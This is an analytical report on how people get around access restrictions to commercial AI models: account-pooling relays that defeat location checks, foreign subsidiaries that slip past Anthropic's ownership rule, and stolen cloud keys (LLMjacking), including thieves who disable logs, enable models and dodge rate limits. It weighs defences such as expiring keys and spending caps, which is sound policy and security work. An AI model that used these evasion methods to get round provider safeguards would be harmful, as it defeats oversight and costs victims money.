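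In 2026, OpenAI still says it does not allow access to its models from China, while Microsoft sells those models to Chinese companies in large quantities. *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, a June Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the business who say ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years. ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent also spent significant sums on AI models. According to an internal transcript from July 2025, Microsoft's then chief commercial officer told staff that AI revenue from its cloud had roughly tripled in China in a year, growing faster than in any other sales territory.

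Microsoft runs data centres near Beijing and Shanghai but does not put OpenAI's models in them. According to Bloomberg's sources, its agreements with OpenAI forbid this for fear that someone would steal the technology. Chinese customers' requests go to data centres in places such as Singapore instead. This arrangement protects the models' weights but does not restrict who may send prompts.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI lets it decide where to sell OpenAI's models. When the two companies revised that contract in April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell the models, which let OpenAI sell through rivals such as Amazon, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). But Exame's *Microsoft negocia US$ 500 milhões em IA com dona do TikTok* (2026) reported that Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032. The revision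 therefore gave OpenAI no obvious way to stop Microsoft from selling the models in China.

In November, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more with Microsoft, mainly on OpenAI's models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), opposed the sale the same day in the committee's *Moolenaar: Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance* (2026). The committee also asked Microsoft for a briefing, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026). Microsoft replied that it takes misuse seriously, enforces its terms and respects its agreements with partners. The request for a briefing does not block a deal, and neither company had announced one by 19 November.

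Microsoft's restrictions are odd if their purpose is to protect American models from copying. They exclude students and hobbyists, who could do little harm, but admit companies that train competing models and have the most to gain from distillation. OpenAI has complained privately to Microsoft about this, according to Bloomberg's sources. In Microsoft's favour, it knows exactly who these companies are, has contracts with them and runs automated monitoring for customers who use its models to build competing products. Much of these companies' spending also supports business outside China. But the same sources say Microsoft does not monitor its customers in China any more closely than others, which weakens the argument that supervision justifies admitting them.

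### How a relay defeats a location check

A VPN changes only the network address, so its user still needs an account with an acceptable card. A relay supplies the account too. The customer's software sends the relay a prompt and a key that the relay issued. The relay confirms that the customer has paid, picks an account from its pool and forwards the prompt with that account's credential. The provider checks the network address, which belongs to a server in a supported country, and the billing country, which is the one on the pooled account. Both checks pass, and the relay sends the provider's answer back to the customer.

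Legitimate aggregators forward requests in much the same way as relays, so banning all forwarding is impractical. Qian says the difference is contractual: an aggregator buys access openly under an agreement with the provider, whereas a relay exists to get around the provider's rules. She also writes that some people supply accounts, others run the servers, and others resell access in small amounts. Hardly anyone does all three. When a provider shuts down one operator, the suppliers and customers remain, so another operator can quickly take over.

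Relays are cheap as well as convenient. Qian found access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, partly because account sellers exploit promotional offers and perhaps steal credentials. But a relay can read and keep every prompt and answer, which gives a company with valuable source code good reason to avoid it. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that relays could leak data and transfer it abroad without authorisation, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). Relays are not legal in China either, since the law there requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, though Qian says most operators escape punishment.

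NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists relays, cloud platforms and aggregators among the routes Chinese AI companies use for distillation. According to the US agencies, these companies spread their requests over many routes and switch automatically when a provider blocks one. A location check on a single route would therefore do little to stop them.

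### Counting the relays

The best public measurement of these relays comes from Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic to trace threats. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* reported the company's findings in September 2026. Team Cymru searched eight days of internet scanning data and confirmed 10,867 relays, nearly all of which ran one of two freely available programs. The count later passed 80,000.

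The relays sat on 457 different networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so a provider could not solve the problem by persuading one or two hosts to act. Blocking whole networks would cut off the lawful businesses that rent servers there.

Team Cymru then looked at the traffic of one cluster, hosted by a few companies in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays in the cluster. Those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1.

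The researchers could not inspect the prompts or answers. They considered the uploads to Anthropic consistent with large-scale automated querying but could not confirm distillation or any other abuse. The ratio is weak evidence for distillation in particular, because a company that wants to train on a model's answers needs a lot of them. Programming assistants may explain it better, because they often send long files and the whole conversation so far with each question and get back a few lines of code.

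The headline figure counts servers, and one server may have a hundred customers or none. Counting addresses doesn't give the number of people either, since an entire office can share one. The increase from 10,867 to more than 80,000 could reflect rapid growth, a wider search, or both. The reported evidence that the customers were in China comes from the 304 relays in one cluster, so the claim that the rest serve the same market is a reasonable inference. The count may also be too low, because a scan probably misses relays that run unusual software. The measurement shows that relays are numerous and widely spread, and that some carry heavy traffic from places where Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell. It cannot show what share of Chinese use of American models goes through them.

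Team Cymru gave the affected providers the addresses it found. The providers can use them to close the accounts behind the relays, though the addresses may stop being useful once the operators move to new ones.

### Whether location checks are worth having

Qian argues that each new control has produced a new way to evade it. Phone checks created a market in foreign numbers, and face checks have created a market in which agents recruit people in poorer countries to sit for verification in person. On this view, the checks fail to keep determined users out, do some harm to the people recruited, and leave the provider knowing less about who is using its model.

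The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of spyware export controls. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to control spyware exports. Some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so vendors set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were weakest. The comparison is imperfect because spyware vendors move to sell, while restricted AI users move to buy, and the seller of a hosted model can cut off a buyer at any time. But the broader point holds, because a company can change its address faster than a government or developer can change a list. The article does not call for abandoning country rules, but it objects to relying on them alone.

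Defenders of the checks can argue that evading them is risky even when relays are cheap. The user has to trust a stranger with every prompt, and may lose access without warning when a provider closes the accounts behind the relay. ByteDance pays Microsoft more than $1 billion a year, which suggests that large companies care about these risks. It would have little reason to pay that much if a relay at a tenth of the price were just as good. But a company of that size also has legal concerns, and some of the money pays for other cloud services.

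The checks also make enforcement simpler. In a February 2026 statement quoted by Commsrisk, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its "regional access restrictions". It is difficult to prove from outside a company that it trained a model on Claude's answers. It is usually easier to show that an account's users were in an excluded country, which is enough to justify closing the account. The US government may eventually want similar grounds for action. CNAS (2026) describes an April 2026 White House memorandum that previewed steps to hold foreign companies accountable for distillation campaigns. For now, the usual penalty is losing the account, which the operator can replace.

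How much the checks achieve depends on what people do after a provider turns them away. If most give up or switch to a Chinese model, the check has worked. If most go to a relay, the provider still serves them but can no longer see who they are, and the few dangerous ones are harder to pick out among the students and programmers. Nobody seems to have measured how many people do each. In a discussion titled *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, one user in China described relays as a lifeline after Anthropic cracked down on VPNs. Another participant asked whether that user would really pay full price given the choice. Some customers use relays for the discount and would not return to the provider even if it lifted its regional restrictions.

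Usage statistics are only weak evidence of where customers are. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, according to Qian, who hints that users in China are part of the reason. Relays and VPN servers in Singapore could account for some of this use, but so could the country's many technology companies and regional headquarters.

On balance, the checks seem worth keeping as a first barrier, since looking up an address costs almost nothing and turns away people who were only mildly interested. The case for making them ever stricter is weaker, because the added burden falls mainly on honest travellers and on people who would otherwise have been visible customers.

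### Travellers, subsidiaries, relays and thieves

Location checks are most effective against people in blocked countries who open accounts on their own. Without a foreign card and phone number, they will probably fail at sign-up, even with a VPN. Those who have both, perhaps from studying abroad, can get through with a VPN and may keep the account until the way they use it reveals where they are.

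The Singapore subsidiary passes the check without deception, because its bank, office and staff are all in Singapore. The check could matter if engineers at its parent company in Beijing began using its account. Requests sent directly from Beijing would stand out, but if the engineers connected through the Singapore office's network, the provider would see a Singapore IP address and Singapore billing details.

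The relay's customer passes as well, unless the provider already knows the relay's address.

Location checks are more useful than identity checks against a thief with a stolen credential. If a key has only been used from an office in Toronto, requests from another continent are suspicious even if they come from a supported country. The customer can also have the platform accept the key only from IP addresses the customer has approved, so that it does not work for a thief elsewhere. OpenAI has a similar requirement for GPT-6 Cyber. Many businesses find this limit inconvenient because their software runs on rented servers whose addresses keep changing. Without the limit, a thief can use the key from almost any supported country.

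## Checking who owns the customer

A company can have a real office, staff and bank account in Singapore while its directors answer to a parent company in China. The parent usually appoints those directors and can replace them if they disobey. An address and registration number don't show who controls a company, so a provider that wants to know has to check the shareholders.

Ownership checks matter most in Singapore. Ang (2026) writes in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that the country has spent decades promising that all sides can trust it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set up applied AI labs there within a year, while Tencent and other Chinese companies increased their investment. A Chinese company's Singapore-registered subsidiary operates under Singaporean law, and Free Press Journal notes that it can sign contracts its mainland parent cannot.

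### Anthropic's rule

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they are based. According to OODA Loop, a news digest, an Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the company wanted "to close a loophole", and a source said the policy was partly aimed at Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore.

The rule excludes organisations whose "ownership structures subject them to control from jurisdictions where our products are not permitted". Anthropic adds that this includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". The general test is control, and majority ownership is one way to meet it. A Chinese company with 40% of a customer's shares and the right to appoint most of its directors would probably control the customer, despite owning less than half of it.

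The threshold refers to companies, so it may not cover individual owners. If a woman living in Shanghai owns all of a software firm in Singapore, no company headquartered in China owns any of it. Anthropic could still argue that she controls the firm from China. The announcement does not make clear whether the firm would be barred, or whether it would matter if she moved to Singapore.

Anthropic adopted the rule mainly because it was worried about Chinese legal compulsion, military use and distillation. It has commercial reasons to oppose distillation, but it also gave up sales by adopting the rule. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reported an estimated revenue loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and an executive expected some of that business to go to competitors.

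Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to follow its policy on supported regions. Anthropic can suspend an account if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking that policy, so it doesn't have to prove who owns a company first. The terms also require customers to help verify their identity and use of the service, but that clause doesn't mention ownership.

### Counting the shares

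Whether one company owns another "directly or indirectly" can depend on how one counts ownership. Suppose A, a company in Shenzhen, owns 60% of B, a holding company in Singapore, and B owns 60% of C, a software firm in Malaysia.

If A owns 60% of B and B owns 60% of C, multiplying the shares gives A 36% of C. That is below the threshold, so C may use Claude. But if control is traced tier by tier, the rule excludes C, because A's majority of B makes B's shares count as A's, and those shares are a majority of C.

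Multiplying the stakes measures A's share of C's profits, while counting tier by tier measures whether A controls C. If C and B pay out all their profits, A receives 36% of C's. But A can choose B's directors, who can choose C's, so A can normally decide what C does. Each added tier reduces the multiplied share. After three tiers of 51% ownership, it is about 13%, but the company at the top still has control. Tier-by-tier counting is the better method for a rule about control, because under multiplication a company could escape the rule by adding a holding company.

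Tier-by-tier counting can also be less strict than multiplying ownership stakes. Suppose A owns 45% of a firm directly and 40% of an investment company that holds another 20% of the firm. Multiplication gives A 45% + (40% × 20%) = 53%, enough to exclude the firm. Tier-by-tier counting gives A only 45%, because A lacks a majority in the investment company and cannot rely on its votes.

Another problem is whether to add together the shares of several Chinese owners. One Chinese company owns 45% of firm D, and another, unrelated one owns 10%. Neither has a majority, but together they own 55%. Whether to add their shares depends on what the rule is for. They should be added if the worry is that Beijing can give both shareholders the same instruction. There is less reason to add them if the worry is that a parent will take the benefit for itself, because the two shareholders are unrelated and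 have different interests.

Anthropic's announcement does not state a method for either problem. Its emphasis on control suggests following the tiers, and the plural "companies" suggests adding the shares, but a customer in D's position would have to ask Anthropic. The US Treasury, in its published sanctions guidance, adds up the shares of all sanctioned owners and follows ownership through each tier in which they hold at least half. The Commerce Department modelled its suspended rule for affiliates of listed companies on the Treasury's method. The table assumes that the owners are Chinese for Anthropic's rule and on the relevant US list for the other two.

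| Rule | C (60% of 60%) | D (45% plus 10%) | Joint venture, exactly half-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | No stated method; probably excluded | No stated method; probably excluded | Below the threshold; excluded only if the Chinese side has control |
| Treasury sanctions | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Commerce Department's affiliates rule, now suspended | Covered | Covered | Covered |

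OpenAI's list of supported countries has no ownership threshold, while the US rule on renting advanced chips depends on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered.

Identifying shareholders can be harder than adding up their stakes. A provider that used the banks' 25% threshold for identifying owners would find D's 45% shareholder but miss the 10% shareholder, whose stake brings the total to more than half.

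### What the *Financial Times* found

Two *Financial Times* investigations in July 2026 showed how differently the developers treat Chinese subsidiaries and how far Anthropic's rule falls short in practice.

OpenAI and Google confirmed that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. All three parents are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, but the sales were lawful. OpenAI justified them by saying it can monitor such customers for misuse, and Google pointed to its ban on distillation. Google added that geographical restrictions alone cannot stop sophisticated users, which is a fair objection to address checks but doesn't apply to ownership checks.

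OpenAI also disclosed that in June it had suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation. It had reported the matter to the US government. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* reports that OpenAI disclosed the suspension after the newspaper contacted it, so outsiders might not otherwise have learned of it. The distillation is only suspected, and Alibaba has not had a public hearing on it.

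Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, told the newspaper that companies based in China should not get the most advanced models, whichever country they use them from. His proposal would in effect make something like Anthropic's rule law for all developers.

A week earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that Chinese companies were getting around that rule. Ant Financial had given employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to the company's Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance did not provide access itself, but five employees said it reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through VPNs. Other companies bought Claude through foreign subsidiaries on cloud platforms, including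 Microsoft's Azure.

None of this reportedly broke US or Chinese law, though it did breach Anthropic's terms. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes Anthropic's response, which includes checking the time zones on users' computers and targeting relays. These measures help find users in China but don't reveal who owns a company. A subsidiary whose staff work in Singapore would show a Singapore time zone.

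### Whether ownership should decide

An ownership rule makes sense if a government can compel a company through its parent, if the parent benefits from what its subsidiary can do, and if the provider can find out who the parent is. Each of these is partly true.

Recent evidence suggests that Beijing can control a company with a foreign address. It blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that presented itself as Singapore-based. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, attributes the decision to Manus's Chinese origins, which made the sale look to Beijing like a transfer of Chinese AI capability to an American platform. The case only partly matches Anthropic's fear, because Beijing stopped a sale and, as far as is publicly known, did not extract a customer's data or direct anyone's use of a model.

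Manus also suggests that shareholdings are an imperfect measure of Beijing's influence. The deciding factor seems to have been where the technology and its founders came from. A start-up in Singapore with Chinese founders and mostly American investors would pass Anthropic's ownership threshold, although its founders may have families and property in China. The threshold would exclude a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority shareholder, even if its engineers, data and managers were all in Sweden. Beijing could put pressure on the carmaker through its shareholder, but the managers could turn to Swedish courts. The rule is easier to defend as a rough proxy for Beijing's influence that a provider can apply to thousands of customers than as a judgement about any one of them.

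The reports about Ant support the premise that a parent benefits from its subsidiary's access. According to them, other employees reached Claude through the Singapore entity. How much the parent benefits depends on the use. It gains some revenue and perhaps some experience from a subsidiary that runs a chatbot for shoppers in Jakarta, and much more from one that collects millions of answers to train a competing model, but an ownership rule treats both subsidiaries the same way.

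A parent company also loses less from exclusion if it can switch to another supplier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reported that within hours of the announcement, the Chinese developer Zhipu offered Claude's users free use of its model and software to help them switch. The Information describes a start-up founder in Beijing who lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, soon after Anthropic introduced ID checks, and was using OpenAI's equivalent by the weekend. As long as other American developers sell to the same companies, Anthropic's rule does little to slow Chinese industry as a whole. It can still make Claude harder to copy, a narrower aim that Anthropic can pursue alone.

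A provider can find the owner when a customer belongs to a well-known group. A subsidiary of Tencent often has Tencent in its name, and a listed parent publishes accounts. Owners of smaller companies are harder to find, because some countries' registers don't show shareholders, a registered shareholder may be holding the shares for someone else, and owners change after sign-up. A company can also avoid the ownership check if its staff subscribe as individuals, as ByteDance's engineers did. Anthropic told Congress in June 2026 that Alibaba had created around 25,000 fraudulent accounts to use Claude. Alibaba has not commented. If the allegation is true, the rule prevented Alibaba from being an open customer but did not stop it from using Claude.

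OpenAI raises a more basic objection, that nationality alone should not decide access and that a company with a Chinese owner may be a good customer. "Nationality" is a loose description of what Anthropic checks, since a Chinese engineer working for a Dutch company can use Claude in the Netherlands. But OpenAI is right that the rule ignores conduct. As published, it offers no exemption for a subsidiary with a clean record and a harmless purpose.

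OpenAI instead admits such companies and monitors what they do. The suspension in June is the best available test of this approach. The monitoring evidently found something, and OpenAI acted on it, but the users had already received answers that nobody can take back. This is a serious weakness against distillation, because the copied answers are the harm. How well monitoring works also depends on who does it, and OpenAI has to rely on Microsoft when Chinese companies use its models through Azure.

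Providers could take a middle course and treat ownership as a reason for closer scrutiny, just as banks apply extra checks to riskier customers. A Chinese-owned subsidiary could use ordinary models after explaining its purpose and accepting a limit on volume, but it could not use the most capable ones. This would be fairer than exclusion and safer than ordinary monitoring. It would also require staff to review each case, and would not resolve Anthropic's worry about compulsion, since a government could order a company to misuse its account after years of legitimate use.

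### Who enforces the rule on a cloud platform

Anthropic's rule also covers organisations that use Claude through cloud services, as The Decoder reported when the rule came out. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that Anthropic had not explained how it would enforce the rule with cloud resellers.

Anthropic (2024) already required customers on Google Cloud to use Claude only in countries it supports. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns that models from other companies may come with the seller's own licence terms. A developer can therefore write its rule into the licence, which binds any customer who accepts it. Somebody then has to check whether the customer's owners comply, which is harder.

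The platform is better placed to check ownership because it has the customer's account, but its published sign-up steps collect little information about owners. Bedrock's form for Anthropic's models has no field for an owner. AWS requires the person accepting its customer agreement to confirm that they have authority to bind the company, but this doesn't show who owns it. Microsoft's setup guide for Claude mentions no ownership check either, so a Singapore subsidiary with an enterprise contract meets its conditions on billing country and subscription type.

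Platforms probably know more than these forms collect. US sanctions extend to companies that sanctioned persons own at least half of, so an American cloud company has good reason to screen its customers' owners. But this screening involves checking names against the Treasury's sanctions list, and most Chinese parent companies are not on it. Platforms can also learn about ownership from their sales staff. Microsoft's account team for a large customer owned by ByteDance or Ant, for example, almost certainly knows who owns it.

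With big customers, the problem may be more a lack of incentive than a lack of information. A platform that refuses Claude to a subsidiary loses revenue to enforce another company's policy. Microsoft would be in an especially awkward position because it already sells OpenAI's models to several of the same groups and would have to explain why they could use those models but not Claude.

The Insider, a Russian news site that summarised the investigation, describes companies registered in Singapore that bought API access to Claude through Azure. Staff in mainland China then reportedly used it over their employers' internal networks. Microsoft would have seen an eligible customer with a Singapore billing account. Anthropic runs the Claude models offered through Microsoft's platform, so it could have examined the traffic, but that too would have come from Singapore. Neither company would have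 noticed much wrong unless someone had looked up the customer's parent company.

On Bedrock, where AWS runs the model, Anthropic knows less about the customer, though that may be changing slightly. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found that AWS's terms now allow it to notify Anthropic of metadata in requests to Anthropic's models, so that usage can be attributed. Metadata is information about a request, not its content. It might help Anthropic notice that one customer is using Claude unusually heavily, but Anthropic would still need the customer's legal name to look up its owners.

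Anthropic says it works with its partners to identify and ban accounts that break its rules. A simple improvement would be for every platform to ask customers for the name and headquarters of their ultimate parent company and pass the answers to Anthropic. Dishonest customers would lie, but a false answer is easier to act on than a missing one, and many subsidiaries of large groups would answer truthfully because their lawyers would insist.

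### Which test cases the rule stops

Anthropic wrote its ownership rule for cases like the Singapore subsidiary. If the subsidiary buys directly from Anthropic under its own name, a search of the company register should show a majority parent in China, and Anthropic can refuse it. If it buys through a cloud platform, the rule still excludes it, but it may get through. OpenAI and Google will sell to the subsidiary, subject to their terms.

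An individual in a blocked country has no shareholders, so an ownership check adds nothing to the checks on identity and location. Reimbursing employees for personal subscriptions is therefore an obvious way for companies to get around the rule.

Checking who owns a relay's accounts does not reveal who owns the companies sending prompts through it. Anthropic could look up the owner of every account in the relay's pool and find only private individuals or small companies with no Chinese parent, while the company sending the prompts might be a Chinese-owned subsidiary that Anthropic had already turned away.

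The thief is using the account of a lawful customer, and that customer's shareholders are exactly who they were before the theft.

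## Stolen credentials: when the account is genuine and the user is not

A credential shows which account a request belongs to, but not who sent it. A thief is therefore treated as having the victim's verified identity, billing country and ownership, along with any approval to use models that refuse fewer requests.

On Azure, an API key is a string of 52 random letters and numbers, which nobody could guess. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) compares it to any other lock and key, which protects nothing once someone else has the key. The complaint alleges that a group used keys stolen from customers to break into a service that Microsoft reserved for those who met its eligibility criteria and gave their correct name, location and contact details. With the stolen keys, the group didn't have to meet these requirements itself.

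### From one break-in to a market

In May 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig documented the first case of what it named LLMjacking. Attackers broke into a server that ran outdated web software, took the cloud credentials they found there, and tested them on ten AI services. They tried to use Claude at the victim's expense. Sysdig also found signs of a relay, which suggested that they planned to sell the access. Cloud customers had to request access to each model at the time, but Sysdig thought this requirement would slow attackers without stopping them.

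Sysdig calculated a worst-case loss of over $46,000 a day. Providers charge by the token, a short chunk of text. Sysdig took AWS's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute and an average price of 1.6 cents per thousand tokens, then assumed that a thief would use the full limit around the clock in each of four data-centre regions.

In the first case, the thieves used models that were already available to the victim's account. By September, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), they were turning off the victim's logs and trying to switch on other models. Sysdig had counted more than 85,000 requests by then, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July.

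Later that July, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using its customers' keys to make images that its rules forbid. It calls the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote the software and others adapted it and sold access. Buyers used it to make, among other things, sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people that December and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

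These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil suit. Microsoft said in its announcement that the group had collected exposed keys from public sources, but its lawyers told the court that they didn't know how the group had obtained all of them.

By early 2026, buyers no longer needed any technical skill because underground marketplaces sold stolen access ready to use (Morin 2026, *LLMjacking*). Google analyst Jamie Collier said his team had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year but was now watching an ecosystem emerge, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. He added that criminals pay little for a private person's AI account but will pay for a company's. The average price of AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026, according to another Google study covered in ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*.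 The number of sellers also rose sharply, so demand must have grown even faster than supply.

Google Threat Intelligence Group published the fullest account of the business, *The Rise of LLMJacking*, in November 2026 with Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before the thieves lost access.

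Google also found that one group often breaks in and another pools the stolen access and sells subscriptions to it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a service that charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable lawful subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google believes the service could profit only with stolen keys.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reported much the same in August, including a case with nearly a million dollars in charges. It found that thieves get keys from published code, badly protected file stores, phishing, and malware on developers' computers. Some keys come from poisoned software packages, which secretly copy the credentials of developers who install them. Google found that attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, which gives access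 to much more than a model.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the crime. Each sees only its own clients and the traps it sets, so none can say what share of cloud customers lose a key in a given year. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that ways of getting access to AI models made up 16% of the AI-related attack techniques it observed, but that figure doesn't measure how many companies were attacked. Still, several competitors independently describe the same pattern, Microsoft put its version before a court, and victims have posted their own bills, so the crime is clearly real and costly even though its overall size is unknown.

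### How quickly thieves find an exposed key

Entro Labs, the research team of a company that sells credential security, deliberately leaked working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit, where developers often leak them by accident, and recorded every attempt to use them. Cabra reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that the first attempt came an average of 17 minutes after a leak, and 9 minutes after in the fastest case. Most visitors were automated scripts, though some seemed to be people using a browser. One visitor checked the account's spending and another listed the models it could use. Hundreds of attempts to run models followed, but all failed because Entro had given the keys too few permissions.

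The 17 minutes is therefore the average time until someone first inspected a key, not until someone first misused one successfully. Cabra doesn't give the number of keys, so the average may rest on only a handful. Entro also put the keys where thieves were most likely to be looking, whereas a key on a private laptop might go unnoticed for years. Cabra is a marketing director at Entro, and his conclusion that customers need real-time detection favors the company's products.

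In an earlier experiment, the security firm Permiso put an AWS key on GitHub on 25 June 2024 and let whoever found it use models on Bedrock. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that intruders began probing within minutes, but heavy use started only about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Most of the prompts were sexual role-play, and a small percentage involved the sexual abuse of children.

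AWS had warned Permiso about the leaked key on the first day, so a customer who acted on the warning would have lost very little. AWS complained, with some justification, that the researchers had deliberately ignored good security practice, but its own safeguards were slow. It did not quarantine the key until 1 August, and the quarantine did not yet cover Bedrock. The account lost access to Bedrock on 6 August, the day after use rose into the thousands of requests. In October, AWS extended the quarantine to several of the relevant functions.

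Customers can no longer count on a 40-day delay. Unit 42 has handled cases in which thieves connected an exposed key to a relay within minutes.

### What an hour costs

In the largest case Google described, a thief supplying the $60 service made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is about 17 calls a second at roughly $2 each, or about $125,000 an hour.

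| Time until someone stops the thief | Approximate loss at this rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $21,000 |
| 1 hour | $125,000 |
| 8 hours, as in the case | $1 million |
| 24 hours, had the thief continued | $3 million |

If a theft begins at a random moment and the victim reacts as soon as the cloud's scheduled spending check reveals it, hourly checks catch it after half an hour on average, at a cost of about $62,500. With daily checks, there is a two-in-three chance that the next check comes after the eight hours are over, and the average loss is about $830,000. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports bills reaching six digits in six minutes, but the passage it quotes from Google uses only the word "quickly". At the rate in this case, the first $100,000 would take about 48 minutes.

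Billing alerts can arrive well after spending passes the set limit, because they depend on billing data that may itself be delayed. *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a post by zanbezi on Google's developer forum, describes a project with an alert set at €80. At the average rate of the theft, the charges would have passed €80 in little more than a minute, but the alert came a few hours late. By the time the owners reacted, the charges showing were about €28,000. The final bill was over €54,000 because some costs had not yet shown up.

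Monitoring the number of requests reveals stolen credentials faster than monitoring spending. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, cites 500 to 1,000 calls a day as typical for one user, and the thief in Google's case made that many in a minute or less. CrowdStrike investigated an even faster burst in May 2026. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, after which the provider's rate limit, a cap on an account's requests in a given period, slowed the thief down.

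Each stolen call also seems to cost more than it used to. MSSP Alert puts the bill for the three-hour burst of July 2024 at $24,000 to $30,000. It counts 80,000 calls, while Sysdig counted 61,000, so each call cost between 30 and 50 cents, compared with two dollars in 2026. More expensive models could explain the difference, as could programming agents that send long files with every request.

### Defences and their gaps

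The simplest improvement is to use credentials that expire. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an intruder who broke into a company in late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked in 2022. A credential that lasted an hour would have expired years earlier. AWS tells customers to use temporary credentials wherever possible, and Microsoft advises against plain API keys for serious work.

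But at $125,000 an hour, even a credential that expires after an hour can be expensive, and a thief who controls the machine that requests credentials can request another. In CrowdStrike's case, the intruder used a long-term key to obtain temporary ones. Google also found thieves using active session tokens, which computers issue after someone has logged in. One group set up a fake sign-up page and tricked visitors into pasting their tokens, which let the group bypass both passwords and second login steps.

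Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a working credential. In Entro's experiment, the thieves had valid keys but couldn't run a single prompt. In several of Mandiant's incidents, the victims had switched their AI services off, and the intruders used stolen keys to switch them on. They couldn't have done this with keys that lacked permission to enable those services. The intruder in CrowdStrike's case lacked some permissions at first, but then gained higher ones and completed the requirements for model access in the victim's name. A first-use form doesn't stop someone who can act as the customer's administrator. Permissions also can't stop a thief from sending prompts to an expensive model with a key issued for that purpose.

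Restricting a key to approved network addresses also prevents a relay from adding the key to its pool, which is why Unit 42 recommends it. The restriction fails if the thief has taken over one of the company's servers, because the requests then come from an approved address.

If these measures fail, a spending cap can still limit the bill by stopping a surge that an alert would only report. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly caps for individual projects in March. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* pointed out that Google's caps take effect after about ten minutes and that customers must pay for anything they use in the meantime. At the rate in Google's own case, those ten minutes would cost $21,000.

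Caps also cut off the customer's own software. A thief who uses up a shop's monthly budget takes its chatbot offline, and some businesses would rather risk a large bill than an outage. A thief with an administrator's credential may also be able to remove the cap. One thief got around rate limits by repeatedly creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud project. A limit that only the provider could raise, after contacting a second person at the customer's company, would be harder to defeat, though it would annoy customers who are growing quickly.

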